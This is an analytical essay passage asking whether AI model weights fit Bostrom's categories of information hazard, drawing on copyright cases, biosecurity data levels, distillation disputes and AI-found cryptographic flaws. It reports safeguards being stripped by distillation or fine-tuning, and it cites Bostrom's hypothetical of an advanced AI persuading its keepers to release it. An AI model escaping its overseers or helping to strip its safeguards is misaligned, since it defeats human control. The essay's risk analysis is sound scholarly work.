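The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models" and its view that it did not need to settle the details of how memorization works. German law has an exception that allows copying for text and data analysis. According to Meese, the court applied it to preparing training material but not to training the model itself. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* adds that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

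In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. In passages reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she describes the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, and finds that they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

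The courts disagree less than these quotations suggest. Getty expressly did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, so the judge did not need to examine evidence of memorization. Her decision depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in a British statute. GEMA, by contrast, argued that particular models had output particular lyrics. It is quite possible that OpenAI's models had stored some well-known songs, that Stable Diffusion had not stored Getty's photographs, and that both courts were right about the facts.

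Stable Diffusion did retain at least some of Getty's watermarks. Getty complained that the model sometimes produced pictures bearing its trade marks, and the judge found some trade mark infringement. Getty puts a watermark on every picture displayed on its websites, so the same few marks would have appeared in a great many training images. This fits the tendency of models to retain what appears most often in their training data.

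*Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court inferred too much from small fragments, such as a 25-word chorus. The post also argues that memorized text does not sit in any one parameter, and that a model that can reproduce a work doesn't necessarily store it in a legally relevant sense. The point about fragments has some force, because 25 matching words are good evidence that the model memorized the chorus but weak evidence that it memorized the rest of the song. The argument about storage may matter a great deal for copyright, but it matters much less for hazards, because someone who extracts a dangerous document from a model has the document whether or not the model counted as storing it.

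Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against the music generator Suno (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). That ruling was not final either.

In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers may differ about the meaning of "infringing copy" and no court had previously considered the phrase in the context of an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026.

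The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, includes two questions about training. In a November 2026 opinion, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court but does not decide the case, recommended that it decline to answer them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives as one reason that there is no evidence that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

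### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Since nobody can grade a file of weights by reading it, one alternative is to grade the data used to train the model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose doing this for biology with Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank pathogen data by what an AI system could learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unconnected.

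| Level | What an AI system could learn | Examples of the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome sequences and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Tests of which species a virus can infect |
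| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and medicine | Sequences labelled with their effects |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Test results for such variants |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and the controls would tighten with each level. The proposal covers only newly created data, not the many sequences that anyone can already download. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer and take away only results that someone had checked. They could not take away the weights of a model trained there on high-hazard data. This last rule comes close to treating the weights as a data hazard in their own right, because whatever made the data dangerous may have passed into them.

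The scheme assumes that a model's abilities closely reflect the information in its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this and call their levels a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses for further testing. They have some early evidence for the link, including that models trained without viral data perform worse on viruses. They expect the greatest danger to come from functional data, which records what a virus does as well as its sequence. They reason that cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's spread from its genome alone.

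That expectation may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data. If models can generalize widely enough from sequences, BDL-1 data could give them abilities that the scheme assigns to BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, and the levels would need revision. As before, generalization makes it harder to link a particular piece of data to a particular danger.

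Restrictions on viral data could also do harm in an outbreak, when laboratories in many countries need the same data quickly to design tests and vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that policymakers lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because real-time sharing can then greatly benefit public health. This exception answers most of the objection, but it does not help in the first days, before anyone knows that the outbreak is significant. A developer could also train a model on the data while they were open, and restoring the restrictions afterwards would not remove what the model had learned.

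Bostrom's examples bring to mind a person who reads the dangerous data, or at least knows what they describe. Under the BDL scheme, data are hazardous because of what a machine can learn from them. Most people would learn very little from a table with a million measurements of how mutations affect a viral protein, and even a specialist might look up only a few rows. A training program can use every row to produce a model that predicts the effects of mutations nobody has measured. The same table might therefore be hazardous to publish now, even if it was fairly safe to publish in 2010.

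If data can be hazardous because of what a machine could do with them, weights should not be excluded from the category of data hazards just because no human can read them.

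## Whether weights are a template hazard or another kind Bostrom listed

The data hazard label fits weights poorly in one respect, because nobody can point to the dangerous part of the file. Bostrom's template hazard concerns information that nobody has spelled out, so it may fit a trained network better. The weights reflect thousands of choices the developers never explained and patterns in the training data that no one has described.

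### What Bostrom means by a template

Bostrom introduces templates by observing that information can pass in ways other than as data, ideas and attention. A firm may succeed because of its processes or how it organizes its staff, and a competitor may copy these. His example for individuals is a bad role model, and he later adds an aspiring writer who picks up bad habits from reading trash.

The formal definition of a template hazard, that presenting a template "enables distinctive modes of information transfer", is less helpful because only the examples show what makes these modes distinctive. In every example, the information is implicit, and the recipient acquires it by imitation, becoming more like the original.

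The word "template" has a history in the study of firms. Bostrom's footnote on imitation cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, use "template" for a working example, and contrast copying one with following principles. D'Adderio (2014), in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, mentions the "McDonald's approach" of reproducing a successful outlet in many places.

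The distinction between principles and templates also applies to AI. The finding that larger networks trained on more text perform better is a principle, and therefore an idea hazard, while a working network that someone can copy is a template. In this sense every released model is a template, though people can use one without imitating it.

### Running a model and fine-tuning it

A person who downloads a model and asks it for a computer program isn't imitating anything. She gets the program without becoming a programmer, much as a company gets a translation from a freelancer without becoming a translator.

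Running a model involves implicit information but no imitation. A restaurant chain that imitates a rival's kitchen learns how to run such a kitchen and can then open more of them, whereas duplicating a file teaches nobody anything. Supporters of the template label could reply that downloading is the most perfect kind of imitation, since a copied file matches the original to the last digit, while a chain never quite reproduces a good branch in a new city. But this stretches the word too far, because people can copy a list of passwords just as exactly and nobody calls the list a template.

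Fine-tuning fits somewhat better, because the user adapts someone else's working example. Companies do this openly. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese open models. A fine-tuned model inherits the original's design and also behaviors that nobody has described. If the original developer trained the model to avoid a political subject, a version fine-tuned for accounting will probably avoid it too, and the accountants may never notice, much as people can pick up a role model's faults without realizing it.

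Weights still fit the template category only partly. A user who fine-tunes a model starts with the original and doesn't need to reproduce it. The changes come from the user's own data rather than from the template.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The usual procedure for language models runs as follows:

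1. The student's developer collects prompts that call for the desired ability, such as reports of faults in computer programs.
2. The teacher answers each prompt, and software saves the prompt with its answer.
3. The developer discards poor answers, for instance repairs that fail a test.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable.

The last step is ordinary training with the teacher's text in place of text by people. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the program reduces the error

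L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that older form the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every option, as well as from its final choice. For a single token, the error is

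L = −Σ q(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, and q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into the", and the teacher gives "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 10%. A student that gives them 50%, 30% and 20% has an error of about 0.887. The lowest possible error is about 0.802, which the student reaches by matching the teacher exactly. A student that saw only the word "cup" would need many more examples to learn that "mug" is the next best choice.

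Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all these probabilities, while customers of a closed service usually get only the text. An open-weight release therefore lets anyone distill from the probabilities, which carry more information than the text.

Distillation has legitimate uses. According to Toner, Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Distillation is closer to Bostrom's template hazard than running or fine-tuning a model is. The student model learns from the teacher's examples how to find a fault in a program, what to check first and when to abandon a line of attack. Nobody writes these methods down, and the student's developer may never learn them.

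Although the saved answers are explicit text, a collection of them is not simply hazardous data if the student learns more from it than the answers state. The best evidence that it does comes from a dispute between AI companies.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to make nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had counted about 16 million exchanges for three other laboratories combined. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to train three versions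 of its Qwen models, concentrating on software engineering and long tasks.

Anthropic found in experiments that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures. Earlier training may already have covered the biology, with distillation adding the ability to reason about it. Even so, the distilled model would have gained something that the exchanges never stated, which the template category requires.

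Claude's safeguards did not pass to the students in the same way, which is unsurprising because the student's developer chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to keep refusals.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check how it traced the accounts. Three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" and notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

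Toner, who directs a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of the practice, but that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so closely. Similarly, a firm that imitates a competitor's processes still needs its own factory and staff.

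A closed model can also be a template, even for an open one. Anthropic had not released Claude's weights, but it attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot AI, which publishes its Kimi models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. If the accusations are right, some of the ability of closed American models may already be in files that anyone can download.

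Template hazard therefore doesn't set an open-weight release apart, because it arises wherever people can collect a model's answers. But a release does remove the developer's means of limiting imitation. Anthropic can close accounts and change what Claude reveals, and EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data.

### Training code and recipes

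Training code states every instruction but often omits the reasons, so it can still carry implicit information. For example, a script might raise the step size gradually over the first 2,000 steps without a comment explaining why. Perhaps the developers tried 500 steps and training failed. Someone who copies the script benefits from that failure without knowing about it.

Toner lists training recipes, the steps used to train a model, among the algorithmic secrets of AI companies. Such secrets are often only a few sentences long, or perhaps one, and researchers frequently carry them in their heads when they change companies. A secret as short as "start with the easier problems" is better classed as an idea hazard, because a competent team can work out the rest. A recipe with hundreds of interdependent settings is closer to a template, which other developers may copy whole because they can't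 tell which parts matter.

Agent programs can also pass on a way of organizing work. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and noted that free agent programs reproduce much of it for anyone who downloads them. Some attackers may have worked it out themselves, since splitting an attack into steps and giving them to an agent is fairly obvious. Those who downloaded a ready-made program acquired another organization's process, almost exactly as the imitating firm does in Bostrom's example.

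### Releases as idea hazards and attention hazards

Like a successful weapons test, a release shows that something is possible, which makes others more likely to attempt it.

Suppose a company thinks a new kind of model has a 20% chance of working. Building one would cost $30 million and, if it works, bring in $100 million. The expected result is 0.2 × 100 − 30, a loss of $10 million, so the company doesn't build it. If another developer then releases such a model, and the company is confident that it can do the same, the expected result becomes a profit of $70 million. The company now has a good reason to start, even though it has learned no technical details.

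An announcement or a paper creates much the same idea hazard as the weights, so a developer who has already published impressive results can't prevent most of it by withholding them. Releasing the weights does make the demonstration more convincing, because rivals can run their own tests instead of relying on ones the company may have chosen to flatter the model. Rivals can also see what size of network was sufficient, which helps them plan their budgets. The idea matters much less to someone who only wants to use the model and already has the finished product.

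Attention hazard, by contrast, concerns things that people could already have found. Most of the vast number of models on Hugging Face would be useless to an attacker, but a launch with good test scores shows people which one to try. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories it accuses, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax already knew about Claude, but it learned from the launch where to find better answers.

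Safety warnings can have the same effect. When a government institute reports how well a free model breaks into computer networks, the report helps defenders prepare but may also interest an attacker who had not considered that model. The attention hazard is greater for a capable open model than for an old chemistry paper, because someone who notices the model can use it the same day.

Signaling and evocation hazards have less to do with weights. A strong release can signal its developer's skill, though it may mislead. Anthropic argues that people wrongly took Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as evidence that American chip export restrictions had failed, because they could not see how much of that progress depended on distillation. A file of numbers has no style that could evoke feelings, although the stories a model writes may.

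### Bostrom's categories for machines

When Bostrom sorts hazards by their effects, he includes a group for information technology, because living things aren't the only things that process and spread information. The main category in this group is the information system hazard, in which an input or interaction makes a non-human information system behave badly. Computer viruses are an example. A laptop that breaks when it's dropped on a hard floor doesn't count, because the harm has to come about through information.

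Weights seldom harm the computer that loads them, though some older file formats allow a weights file to run hidden commands when a program opens it. A malicious file of this sort would clearly be an information system hazard, but it would endanger the person who downloads it, while worries about open weights mostly concern what that person might do to others.

A closer match is the information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a government database with vast amounts of information about citizens, which a trustworthy government might build and an untrustworthy one might later inherit. Likewise, an open model that writes malicious code on request has not malfunctioned. The worry about who inherits the system is stronger for a model release, because everybody gets the model at once.

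One difficulty with this category is that it is unclear whose specifications count. If the developer trained a model to refuse such requests and a user trained the refusals away, the model now meets the user's specifications but violates the developer's. A second difficulty is that the category concerns the operation of a system, such as a government database that the government can, at least in principle, switch off, while the main concern about weights is how easily they spread.

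Bostrom suggests that a worse government elsewhere may see the database as an "inspiring precedent" and build its own, and he connects this with idea hazard and attention hazard. That government would still have to build the database, whereas it could download a copy of an open-weight model.

An artificial intelligence hazard arises when the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it controls at the outset. Bostrom contrasts this with a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle loaded with missiles. He has in mind a very advanced system whose own ingenuity makes it dangerous, perhaps one that persuades its human keepers to release it. A novice who uses a downloaded model for an attack is a different case, because the novice chose the aim. AI agents narrow this difference, since the user may supply only a goal and leave the rest to the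 model.

Bostrom's paper is inconsistent about where artificial intelligence hazards belong. The summary table lists them as a kind of information system hazard, but the text mostly excludes them from that category, apart from special cases such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. Bostrom explains in a footnote that an AI is an information system in one sense, but so is a human brain, and a category covering everything intelligence might do would not be very illuminating.

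Bostrom still counts the risks of AI as development hazards, which arise when progress in a field of knowledge gives people greater capabilities that lead to harm. His main example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb. He would also apply the term to a technology that lends itself to abuse by "a wide range of individuals, groups, or states", a description that fits a capable open-weight model well.

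The development hazard category is too broad, though, to help a developer much. Bostrom includes medical advances that save infants, because these might contribute to overpopulation. A powerful model is a development hazard even if its developer keeps it on private servers, so the label doesn't separate the risk of creating the model from the added risk of publishing its weights.

### Whether the typology needs a human who understands

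Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not require that anyone know the information, nor does it limit the harm to the person who knows it. Critics still often say that his typology assumes a human who understands the dangerous information, and popular definitions encourage this view. The discussion site LessWrong defines an information hazard as true information that could harm people or other sentient beings "if known". Convergence Analysis, a research group, complains that some people use the term even more narrowly, for knowledge that harms only the person who has it.

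Several of Bostrom's hazards can affect people who don't understand the information. Someone can emulate a bad role model without noticing. He also cites a 1997 Japanese cartoon whose flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Flashing lights can trigger seizures in sensitive people whether or not they follow the story.

An information system hazard does not need a human recipient. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine and can do damage without anyone reading it. The criticism is therefore wrong about Bostrom's paper, in which a hazard requires neither understanding nor a human recipient.

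It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Bostrom doesn't discuss capability artifacts, which people can copy like any other data and use without understanding them. In his examples of information that enables deliberate harm, the recipient usually has to contribute skill. The idea of a fission bomb is enough only for "a suitably prepared developer", and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is of little use without engineers. This is only a tendency, since a burglar who learns when a family will be away needs much less skill. In the part on information technology, computers mostly appear as systems that bad inputs disrupt or as tools that somebody already operates.

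Bostrom comes close to describing model weights when he discusses biology. The genomes of Ebola and smallpox were already public, and he worried that machines for making DNA were becoming better and more widely available. Better machines can make the same data more dangerous by reducing the skill needed to use it. But a capable model can itself do much of the work that a genome leaves to the person who has it.

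Bostrom thus allows for information that nobody understands, for machines that process it, and for tools that serve harmful ends, but under separate headings. His list is also meant to cover only some of the ways information can do harm.

The table below applies Bostrom's six modes and the most relevant of his other categories to a capable general-purpose model, its training code and a paper about it.

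| Category | Weights | Training code | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Partly: memorized text fits well, but nobody can pick out the dangerous part of a general ability | Partly: the instructions are exact, but the user must add data and computing power | Sometimes: only if it includes dangerous details |
| Idea hazard | Yes: rivals can confirm that the ability is possible and see how large a network it takes | Partly: it reveals a method, but readers can't see the result without training a model | Yes: a reported success may be all that a strong laboratory needs |
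| Attention hazard | Yes: a launch tells people which model to try, and they can use it at once | Yes: it points builders to a method worth copying | Yes: it points readers to a promising approach, though they still have to build the system |
| Template hazard | Depends on use: no for running, partly for fine-tuning, yes for distillation | Yes: others can copy choices that the developers never explained | Weakly: it mostly states principles and leaves out unwritten practice |
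| Signaling hazard | Slightly: the model's quality suggests how skilled its developer is | Slightly: it reveals how carefully the developer works | Slightly: the choice of subject can affect the authors' reputations |
| Evocation hazard | No: the file has no style, though the model's answers do | No: few people have strong feelings about a training script | Rarely: a vivid account of misuse might tempt someone |
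| Information system hazard | Rarely: only if the file harms the computer that loads it | Rarely: only if someone has hidden malicious commands in it | No: a computer doesn't run a paper |
| Information infrastructure misuse hazard | Largely: an installed model can work as its user intends and serve a harmful purpose | Weakly: it can work as intended, but it yields only a model | No: a paper is not a working system |
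| Artificial intelligence hazard | Possibly: if the model is advanced enough to be dangerous through its own ingenuity | Indirectly: someone could use it to train such a model | Indirectly: it could help someone design such a model |
| Development hazard | Yes: it gives a new capability to a wide range of people | Yes: it lets more groups build models | Yes: it adds to the knowledge that makes stronger models possible |

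## The case for a separate category

None of Bostrom's categories both covers the abilities that model weights give their users and helps a developer decide whether to release a model. Some writers have added a category for usable software, and others have questioned whether a model is just information.

### Product hazard and the skill of the misuser

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) discusses research on generating fake faces, voices and text. It loosely adapts Bostrom's list of information hazards, keeping data and attention hazards and adding product hazard, and links each hazard to the people it would help.

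| Hazard | What the research supplies | Example | Who becomes more likely to misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hazard | Software that people can use directly for harm | A rootkit, which helps an intruder keep hidden control of a computer | People with minimal technical skill, or with a weak motive such as fun |
| Data hazard | Detailed information or outputs that create a risk if they spread | Easy nuclear blueprints | People with some technical skill but no access to high-quality researchers |
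| Attention hazard | Notice of a risky idea or of risky data | The idea of using a cloned voice in a scam | People who had not realized that the technology could help them |

Under this scheme, the type of hazard depends largely on how much a misuser still has to supply. The mention of weak motives matters because a ready-made tool also tempts people who had the skill to make one but couldn't be bothered. For example, someone who would never spend a month on a prank might spend ten minutes on it.

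By this test, weights should be a product hazard whenever a beginner can use them. Yet Ovadya and Whittlestone list "models, training data or code for harmful software" among their examples of data hazards. They may have meant all models or only those for harmful software, but either way they grouped models with the blueprints rather than the rootkit.

That was reasonable in 2019, when running a published model usually took some programming. Their own example of synthetic faces shows how this can change. Specialists could generate fairly convincing faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. Language models have also become easier for non-specialists to use. A small model that runs on a laptop is close to a finished product, and one that needs rented data-centre GPUs is only somewhat further from it.

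Weights can therefore move from data hazard to product hazard when somebody else publishes an app, without any change in the file. This is arguably an advantage for developers, who have to consider which tools other people have published or soon will, even though one expects a classification to describe the thing itself. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn of an "access ratchet", in which a technology becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved worthwhile for misuse.

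The line between the two categories is also blurred. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, uses an eight-step scale of availability, from an idea to a ready-made product. Trained models come sixth, just below source code. Hagendorff expects that "deskilling", a gradual fall in the knowledge required, will let more people use harmful applications. If he is right, any fixed line between data and product will need redrawing every few years.

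### Information and tool

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the file, and on a suitable computer they can also run it to do tasks such as writing the conclusion of an essay. A developer can therefore release the file, or keep it and let people use the model only in certain ways. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work in the second way, sending customers the DNA but keeping the printer.

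The distinction affects what a developer can achieve by withholding part of a release. A government can reveal how many warheads it has while keeping their locations secret. "How to" information is harder to divide, because there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found a substitute online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Withholding the code therefore favored persistent users, and persistence is at best loosely related to good intentions.

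Shevlane cites Colburn's *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (1999) for the idea that software has a dual nature, but Colburn's view is more complicated. Colburn begins with a cryptography book that the US government would let its author export on paper, but not with a disk of the same programs. Disputes of this kind later reached the courts. Some writers had responded to such puzzles by calling software a machine made of text. Colburn rejects this because text is a description, and a description can't move electrons.

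Colburn separates software's medium of description from its medium of execution. When a programmer writes c = a + b, another program translates the line into three steps: copy a into a register (a small store inside the processor), add b to it, and copy the result to c. Further software turns those steps into ones and zeros, and loading them puts the computer's memory into a physical state that makes its circuits do the addition. The description matches the electrical events because engineers designed languages and processors to make them match. Colburn calls the result a "concrete abstraction".

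This account fits an ordinary program better than it fits weights. Colburn's chain starts with a line that a programmer understood and intended. A model's inference code has such lines, but nobody wrote one describing how the model translates Finnish, so for that ability the chain starts near the bottom, with the numbers. Weights are information in the sense that people can copy and send them, but a reader can learn much less from them than from source code, so if software has two sides, weights are mostly on the tool side.

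In *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, Irmak objects that nothing can be both essentially in space and essentially outside it. Irmak compares software to a musical work, which people create but which has no location. Breaking a Windows 7 disc does not destroy Windows 7, and Firefox is still Firefox after an update changes its code. On this view, a piece of software ceases to exist only when its authors and all copies are gone, nobody remembers it and nobody will ever run it again.

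Nobody can memorize trillions of numbers, and developers who lost every copy of a model's weights could only train a similar model. A model's survival therefore depends almost entirely on its copies, which an open-weight release multiplies. Irmak also holds that software remains the same software through changes if its history is continuous. On that view, a copy with its refusals trained away might count as the same model, which would help a regulator who wanted one rule to cover the original and its altered versions.

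In *Mind the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, Wiggershaus (2025) rejects the dual nature of programs on different grounds. "Program" is one word for several related things. In "That program is well written. It runs fast", "well written" describes a text and "runs fast" describes a physical process, so no single thing has to be both abstract and concrete. People connect the two by implementing the program, which means getting a machine to carry it out.

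Wiggershaus leaves open whether deep neural networks count as programs. "Model" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a design, a file or a running system. Separating these meanings turns Shevlane's claim into two simpler ones, that the file is information and that the running system is a tool. This removes the paradox but not the practical difficulty, because anyone with the file and a suitable computer can easily run it.

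### What weights share with exploits and printable files

Supporters of a special category for weights need to identify features that older hazards lack, since a puzzle that applies to all software can't justify treating weights differently. Two older hazards are good test cases. One is a ready-made exploit program, which breaks into computers through a known flaw. The other is a printable object file, which a 3D printer can turn into something solid, such as a gun part.

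Some familiar lists of features don't justify a separate category. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, gives five distinctive properties of downloadable models, such as greater customizability and no way to withdraw access. These properties distinguish an open model from a closed one, but not from a printable file, which people can also copy, alter and use in private.

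People already use other tools without understanding them. Script kiddies run exploits they could not have written, and someone with a 3D printer can print part of a gun without knowing how a gun works. Both still have to do some technical work, such as choosing an exploit's settings or cleaning up and assembling the printed parts. Models differ from these tools only in degree, but the difference is large, because a user can describe the goal in a sentence and ask the model for help with the technical work.

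A single model file also contains many abilities, as does a hacker's toolkit with hundreds of exploits. But the toolkit's publisher can list the exploits and delete one without affecting the rest, whereas a model's abilities share the same weights and work together. Someone can, for example, ask in Portuguese for a program based on a Finnish manual. A closer comparison is a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into a working program. It works for almost any program, harmful or not, and nobody can remove the harmful part. But the programmer has to bring the whole idea, whereas a model also supplies much of the knowledge. This looks like a difference in kind from exploits and printable files, but it is again a difference of degree from a compiler and a good library together.

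People who publish a model's weights may not know everything the model can do. Ordinary software is written for a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, engineers write a specification of what a device should do, and that specification determines whether the device is working correctly. Someone who writes an exploit knows which flaw it attacks. A model's developer has training goals and test results, but no specification that covers all of the model's abilities.

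Still, people have always published things without knowing all their uses. A mathematician may prove a theorem that helps codebreakers fifty years later. The codebreakers have to do further work, though, while the first person who thinks to ask can use a model's unknown ability right away. Drugs are a closer comparison, because their undiscovered effects already occur in the patients who take them. But a general-purpose model probably has far more undiscovered uses than a drug.

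Ease of alteration is also a matter of degree. Programmers share source code partly so that others can change it, and anyone with free design software can edit a printable file. Both kinds of editing require understanding the part being changed. Someone fine-tuning a model needs only examples of the behavior they want and does not have to know how the weights produce it. Farmers likewise bred animals for milk or wool for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Fine-tuning is much faster than breeding, and a fine-tuned model is easier to copy than an animal.

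### Models that find new hazards

The most promising argument for a difference in kind is that models can produce further hazardous information. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applies Bostrom's definition to model outputs, such as a leaked trade secret or a correct inference about someone's private life. In these cases the model is a source of information hazards, whether or not it is one itself.

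Models can now also discover dangerous information that nobody knew. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic offered the reassurance that neither attack affected any system in use, which may be why it published both.

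Once a model has found an attack, code for the attack can spread without the model. That code is a second, much smaller capability artifact. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that anyone can check the HAWK result by running the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The person running it does not have to follow the mathematics.

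The case of 5 December 2026 was more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which the US government wants everyone to adopt quickly.

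The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models, which could produce more such findings, and are adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Keeping the findings secret would achieve little if a similar model were free to download. Suppose each attempt by such a model has a probability p of rediscovering a weakness. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

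P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99.3% of the time. These figures are invented, and a model's attempts are not fully independent because it may repeat the same mistake. But anyone who has the file can keep trying, and people all over the world can try at once. The safety of a secret that a widely available model can rediscover therefore depends on how many resources the search takes.

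The statement also creates an idea hazard, because attackers can now infer that the older cryptography has weaknesses and have more reason to look for them. The companies could hardly have explained the urgency of moving to new standards without revealing this much. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies now aim to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They accept that other laboratories may make similar discoveries, so secrecy here mainly gains time.

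A capable model differs in kind from an exploit program or a printable file. An exploit program contains one attack, which stops working on any computer whose owner has fixed the flaw, and a printable file yields the same object each time. People can use a capable model to look for the next flaw after defenders fix the last one.

A model's ability to find unknown flaws in software is not entirely new. For decades, security researchers have found many such flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed strange inputs to other software until it crashes. A model searches much more widely and can explain or exploit what it finds, but the claim that no older object combines all five features is easier to defend than the claim that this one ability is unprecedented. A fuzzer contains no knowledge of chemistry, for example, and a human cryptographer has most of the features but cannot be stored on a hard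 drive.

### Four ways to classify weights

People who agree about these features still disagree about the label. The simplest option is to widen "data hazard" to include data that enable harm as well as data that describe something harmful. Security specialists often think of weights this way already. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names model weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, who call for special care with weights, partly because a thief could sometimes use the whole model for a tiny fraction of its training cost.

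Weights also leak the way data does. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Meta approved researchers one by one for access to its LLaMA model, and someone leaked the weights a week later.

People can use a model to do harm without having its weights. A customer who persuades a closed model to write an exploit has received no weights, so a company could guard them perfectly and still sell a dangerous ability. Supporters of the information hazard label can answer that it was only ever meant for the spread of files. But the label would then also cover every harmful program, which would erase the distinction that Ovadya and Whittlestone introduced the term "product hazard" to make.

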